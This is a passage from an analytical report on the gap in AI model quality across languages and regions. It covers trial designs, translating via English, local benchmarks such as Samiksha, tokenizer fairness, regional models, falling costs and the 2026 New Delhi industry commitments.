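The gain per task rises with distance from the centre if the alternatives get worse faster than the assistant does, so the answer probably varies by user and task. For school mathematics in a major language, the best models score only a few points lower, while good teachers may be very scarce, so users far from the centre could easily gain more. For official statistics about Nigeria or a letter in Acehnese, the assistant is much worse, and a neighbour or a local office may do better.

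### The comparison that would decide

To settle the question for a particular task, researchers would have to run the same trial at two distances from the centre. Some people in each place would get the assistant and others would not, and everyone would do comparable tasks with the same marking. Then

value gradient = (with − without, near) − (with − without, far)

where each term is a group's average result. A positive number would mean that people near the centre gain more. The studies above each supply only part of this. Tests of models compare the quality of answers in two places but omit people working without the assistant. The trials in Sierra Leone and Kenya include such people, but each took place in only one country. Comparing their results with those of American trials would mix the effect of distance with differences in the product, the task and the way researchers measured success.

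No published trial seems to make the whole comparison with a general-purpose assistant. One reason may be that such a trial would have to be large. Suppose researchers repeated the Sierra Leone trial in a rich country with the same precision. The implied standard error of each effect is about 0.12, so the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.17 (0.12 × √2). The two estimated effects would have to differ by about 0.33 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant, which is more than the whole effect in Sierra Leone. If the true difference were half the Sierra Leone effect, researchers would need roughly 300 classes in each country for even a 50 per cent chance of detecting it.

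A cheaper design would stay within one country. Researchers could recruit Nigerians who speak both Hausa and English, randomly give them an assistant in Hausa, an assistant in English or no assistant, and have them all do the same task. The people and their alternatives would be the same on average in all three groups, so any difference in results between the two assistant groups would show how much value is lost because of the language gap. Nigerians who speak only Hausa might gain a different amount, because their alternatives are probably worse, so a second trial could compare the Hausa assistant with no assistant among them.

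## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

Users who know English can avoid most of the language gap by writing in English. People who don't can ask the assistant to translate their question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back.

*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested this approach in March 2026 with 50 questions in English, Kazakh (about 19 million speakers) and Mongolian (about 6 million). Thirty covered general facts, reasoning and technical subjects, and the other 20 covered Kazakh and Mongolian culture. Eight models answered each question both directly and by way of English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness against reference answers. The table gives the marks as percentages of the maximum.

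| Models | English | Kazakh, direct | Kazakh, via English | Mongolian, direct | Mongolian, via English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained mainly on English | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Two "bilingual" (Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2) | 91.2 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 79.7 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| All eight | 90.7 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 |

On average, the models scored 13.8 points lower in Kazakh than in English, and 16.7 points lower in Mongolian. More than half of each gap comes from Aya Expanse, which often wrote Kyrgyz when asked for Kazakh. Without it, the gaps shrink to about 6 and 8 points. Beibitkhan describes Aya Expanse as built for Turkic languages but cites a paper about a different Aya model, so Aya Expanse's developers may not have intended it to write Kazakh.

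Translating first raised the bilingual models' scores by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. It lowered the scores of the five English-first models, which include Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, by about a point. These changes are small for a test of this size. Each bilingual average rests on 100 answers, so 2.2 points is 13 marks out of 600. Beibitkhan reports no significance test.

The pattern does make sense, because

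score via English = score in English × share of it that survives both translations

In Kazakh, translating first raised the bilingual models' score from 87 to 89 per cent of their English score, but lowered the English-first models' score from 96 to 94 per cent. Translating first helps only when a model translates a language better than it answers in it, so it becomes less useful as direct answers improve. Translating also shortened the answers by about 40 per cent, although their marks for completeness hardly changed.

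Fluent prose was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Average fluency fell by 11 points in Kazakh and 12.5 in Mongolian. However, answers in the wrong language scored zero for fluency, and a zero for one of the eight models would lower the average by 12.5 points. The other seven models therefore probably lost most of their marks for wrong or incomplete content. An AI judge may also have scored their Kazakh too high.

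### What translation loses

Translating a question into English can lose a distinction that matters. Hindi has separate words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, but English uses "uncle" for both, which could change the answer to a question about inheritance. Translation also removes a clue to where the user lives. A tenancy question in Hausa probably comes from Nigeria or Niger, but the same question in English could come from anywhere.

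These losses are largest for questions about local life. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of culturally grounded tasks in 14 languages, translating the questions into English lowered accuracy by about 8 points, to 36.4 per cent. The researchers suspect that translation removes cultural context, though translation errors could also lower accuracy. Romanou and colleagues found a similar drop for commercial models on questions about local facts.

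Writing in English and mentioning one's background doesn't make up for the loss. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared models' answers to 600 questions about personal relationships, given either in another language or in English as a "native speaker" of that language. The two methods produced different advice, but the difference does not show which advice was better.

*No One Fits All* (2026) concludes that no fixed way of prompting suits every language and task, and trains a program to choose one for each question. Without such a program, a bilingual user could reasonably try English for a maths problem and their own language for a question about local customs.

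### Local documents and local tests

A *deployer* is an organisation that builds a service on someone else's model, such as a clinic with a chatbot for patients. Deployers can supply documents that the model lacks. Coelho and colleagues found that models given the right news article judged claims from poorer regions almost as well as claims from richer ones. According to Anthropic, India's statistics ministry has launched a server that lets AI systems query national statistics through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data. A similar server in Nigeria could help models answer the kind of question they failed in *NaijaFacts*, if someone kept it up to date.

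Some fixes take much less work. In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues tested models on questions from people in India and found that answers in Bengali sometimes assumed the user was in Bangladesh. For example, an answer about paying an electricity bill online named Bangladeshi payment services. Nobody had told the models where the user was, and more Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh than in India. A deployer in Kolkata could probably prevent most of these mistakes by stating the user's location in the model's instructions, though Bhat and colleagues have not tested this.

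Deployers also need their own tests, because public ones seldom resemble what their users ask. For example, *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a service offering reproductive health information in Tagalog be tested on that subject and on the obstacles people face in the Philippines, as well as on Tagalog in general.

*Samiksha* describes a way to build such a test. The researchers asked 14 civil-society organisations which topics mattered in health, law, education and finance. Native speakers then wrote more than 23,000 questions in ten Indian languages and Indian English. In one, a user asks how to change gynaecologists without awkwardness, because her current one tells her mother everything. A translated medical exam probably wouldn't include that question.

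Exam questions are cheaper to collect and mark. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) contains 74,166 of them from Indian government and professional exams in agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. But the test covers only English and Hindi, and choosing among four options is different from answering a farmer's open-ended question about a sick crop.

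Even a good local test can favour different models depending on how people rate the answers. In *Samiksha*, GPT-5 came last of 14 models when native speakers rated answers one at a time, but second when they chose between two answers. The single ratings of the best and worst models differed by only 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 3, so their order means little. People judged both answers bad in 24 per cent of the paired comparisons, so a deployer should set a minimum standard as well as pick the best model available.

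### Training text and feedback

Developers can give a language more weight in training. Suppose a developer with a fixed training budget raises Hausa's share of the text from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Hausa gets ten times as much text, and everything else gets 0.9 per cent less. In experiments by Gaber and colleagues, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of times a fact appeared. By that rule, for each point of accuracy Hausa gains, every other language loses about 0.004 of a point.

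If the developer does the same for 50 languages, their combined share of the text rises from 5 to 50 per cent, and the share left for all other languages falls from 95 to 50 per cent. Each of those other languages then loses 0.28 of a step. This calculation ignores what the model learns from one language and can use in another. It also assumes that ten times as much Hausa text exists, because repeating the same pages adds no new facts.

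Machine translation can produce more text cheaply. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 27B to translate questions, written reasoning and answers, which took about 750 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip per billion tokens. At $3 an hour, a billion tokens would cost $2,250 and 100 billion would cost $225,000, a small sum for a leading AI company.

The quality of machine-translated text is a bigger problem than its price. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper on low-resource languages, warns that such text may be imprecise and lack cultural understanding. A model trained on it may also become better at reading machine translations than ordinary writing, which Singh and colleagues suspect has happened with Yoruba. A model trained on American tenancy guides translated into Hausa learns more of the language but nothing about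 Nigerian law.

Around August 2025, Anthropic began curating better training data in ten widely spoken Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. It says this improved its models, but its announcement gives no figures for the gain or for any loss in other languages.

There is less evidence about feedback from native speakers. Bhat and colleagues collected 150,000 native-speaker assessments, nearly 14,000 per language, and used some of the data to bring AI judges closer to human preferences. The judges became more reliable but still had limitations. Developers could use such judges to score an assistant's answers during training, but the study did not do this, so it doesn't show whether an assistant tuned this way would serve Tamil speakers better or others worse.

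### Fairer tokenizers

Researchers have tested tokenizers much more carefully. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) trained 39 models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, alone or paired with English. A tokenizer designed to treat languages more equally fit 20 to 48 per cent more text into the same number of tokens, depending on the language. The models' accuracy at recalling facts rose by an average of 7 percentage points.

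Training on more text did not fully explain why the models became better at predicting text, since some of the improvement remained when the researchers compared models trained on equal amounts. This is stronger evidence that tokenizers affect quality than the earlier correlations across African languages. But all five languages have plenty of text, and a commercial model trained on far more text might gain less.

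Because all languages share a limited vocabulary, making a tokenizer fairer to one language can make it worse for others. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) studied 123 models and 54 tokenizers. It found that nine measurements of a tokenizer, taken separately for each language, correctly predicted which of two tokenizers would produce the better model 89 per cent of the time. Developers could use these measurements to discard poor designs before paying to train a model.

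Narrowing the gap can also take more computation. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) compared four tokenization methods in 11 Southeast Asian languages. MYTE, which splits words to reflect their grammar, gave the best results in translation and in drawing inferences from sentences, but it needed more computation and compressed text less well. The study recommends Parity-aware BPE, a version of the usual method that adds each new token for whichever language the vocabulary currently serves worst. It compressed text efficiently and did fairly well on the tasks.

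*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) built a separate tokenizer for each language, with equal amounts of text and vocabularies of equal size, and the number of tokens still varied widely between languages. Using parallel translations made little difference, so collecting the same documents in every language does not solve the problem. Giving each language its own best vocabulary size helped considerably, as did allowing tokens to span the space between two words. Features of the languages themselves therefore matter, but developers can compensate for much of their effect.

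Most of these changes require training a new model. Churchill and Skiena propose a cheaper way to repair an existing one by adding tokens for characters that the old vocabulary split into pieces. They tested it in 12 low-resource languages on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The model's internal state after reading text encoded with the new tokens was often similar to its state after reading the same text in the original encoding. That is encouraging, but similar internal states do not guarantee equally good answers.

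### Regional and specialised models

Governments and communities can pay for datasets, subsidise computing, or build their own models. Stanford HAI describes regional models that cover 10 to 20 languages and others that cover only one. A model that covers fewer languages has more capacity for each, but the groups that build these models usually have much less money and training text than the largest companies.

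Foreign models came first on the Indian questions in *Samiksha*, ahead of Indian models including Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and BharatGen's Param-1. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had the best ratings when answers were judged singly, and Google's Gemma 3 27B won the paired comparisons. Foreign models also came first on each of the four qualities that people rated, including knowledge of local culture. Size is part of the reason, since Param-1 has 2.9 billion parameters and Qwen3-235B has 235 billion. But Gemma 3 27B has only 27 billion, so a general model can do well in Indian languages without being that large.

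In Southeast Asia, the regional model SEA-LION did about as well as Gemma 3 27B but trailed the leading closed models in maths. Regional developers can build on a strong open model in this way instead of starting from scratch. They may also want a regional model for reasons other than quality, such as keeping data in the country or avoiding dependence on a foreign supplier.

A smaller model can still outperform a large general one on a narrow task. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) cites *AfroBench* results in which models trained for one task beat large general ones in African languages. Shikwambane writes for Lelapa AI, which sells small language models and helped create *AfroBench*, and the general models in those results are now old. The advantage is most likely to last where the task never changes, native speakers have labelled plenty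 of examples, and the model has to work with noisy recordings or a poor connection.

Cost can also decide whether a specialized model is worth building. Suppose a farming charity spends $50,000 on a small model that sorts Hausa messages by crop, and saves $0.002 per message compared with a general assistant. It breaks even after 25 million messages. If general models become much cheaper before then, the saving shrinks and the charity may never recover its money.

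### Will general progress close the gap?

If models keep getting better and cheaper, smaller languages may need no special effort. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a model that costs ten times what a user in Kano can afford becomes affordable in about 11 months (log 10 / log 13 = 0.9 years).

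The rate at which prices fall varies widely by task. Epoch AI earlier estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths test and 3.2-fold on another. At the slowest of these rates, the user in Kano would wait about two years.

Falling prices also make token premiums more affordable, but don't remove them. Amharic takes 5.9 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer OpenAI uses for GPT-5. If prices fall 13-fold a year, an Amharic speaker will pay today's English price in about eight months, but by then an English speaker will pay about a sixth of that.

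Small models catch up quickly as well. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. But the measures behind this estimate, such as MMLU, rely heavily on English, so a small model that matches last year's best in English may be far behind it in Khmer. Anthropic's cheapest model has made progress in Yoruba, which gives some reason for optimism.

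Catching up on old abilities doesn't close the gap if new ones keep arriving at the centre first. If users far from the centre get each level of ability after a fixed delay, then

gap = delay in years × progress at the frontier per year

Epoch AI found that the leading score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If assistants for users far from the training population stayed one year behind, the gap would have grown from 6 to 14 points, even though everyone's assistant improved faster than before. Keeping the gap at 6 points would require cutting the delay to about five months. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because Epoch's index does not measure languages separately.

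Agents are the clearest example of a new ability that reopened a gap. They did markedly worse in other languages than in English, even in languages where the best models had nearly matched their English scores on translated exams. General progress will probably keep narrowing the gap on any fixed test of common knowledge and reasoning, but it is much less likely to provide information that nobody has put online, such as a local by-law.

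### Incentives and the New Delhi commitments

Companies have most reason to improve their models in languages with many potential customers, such as the ten that Anthropic chose in India. A company that charges a flat monthly fee also saves money if its model uses fewer tokens for Tamil. One that charges by the token may lose revenue unless the lower cost to users attracts more customers.

Public promises can add some pressure. Companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI among the signatories.

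The companies voluntarily committed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). They can choose their own tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. This makes the commitments easier to keep but the results harder to compare.

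Several signatories have since published work that fits the commitments. Google released ATLAS, its study of AI use, with data from April 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI continued to publish usage figures. But Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026) came out three days before the signing, so at least some of this work was already under way.

There is less evidence of progress on testing. Meta's *OmnilingualGAIA2* came out after the signing, but it covers only languages with plenty of text. In February, Anthropic announced that it was building tests of agriculture and law for India with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, two of the organisations behind *Samiksha*, and that it planned to publish the tests. BharatGen's *BhashaBench* dates from 2025, before the commitments. None of this shows that the commitments changed what any signatory did.

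Five months after the signing, coverage was still poor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the commitments in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) and notes that most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 languages. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI promises to track what companies do about their summit pledges. Bhatia and colleagues go further and call for independent tests, regular publication of detailed results, and reports back to the communities that helped create the tests.

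Money for infrastructure may help more people get online without improving the answers they receive. Microsoft says in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026) that it is on pace to invest $50 billion in the Global South by the end of the decade. That money is not all for languages, because better multilingual and multicultural AI is one part of a five-part programme that also includes infrastructure and training. For a language such as Acehnese, with few customers to attract a large company, public or charitable funding may be the only way to pay for new text and native-speaker tests.
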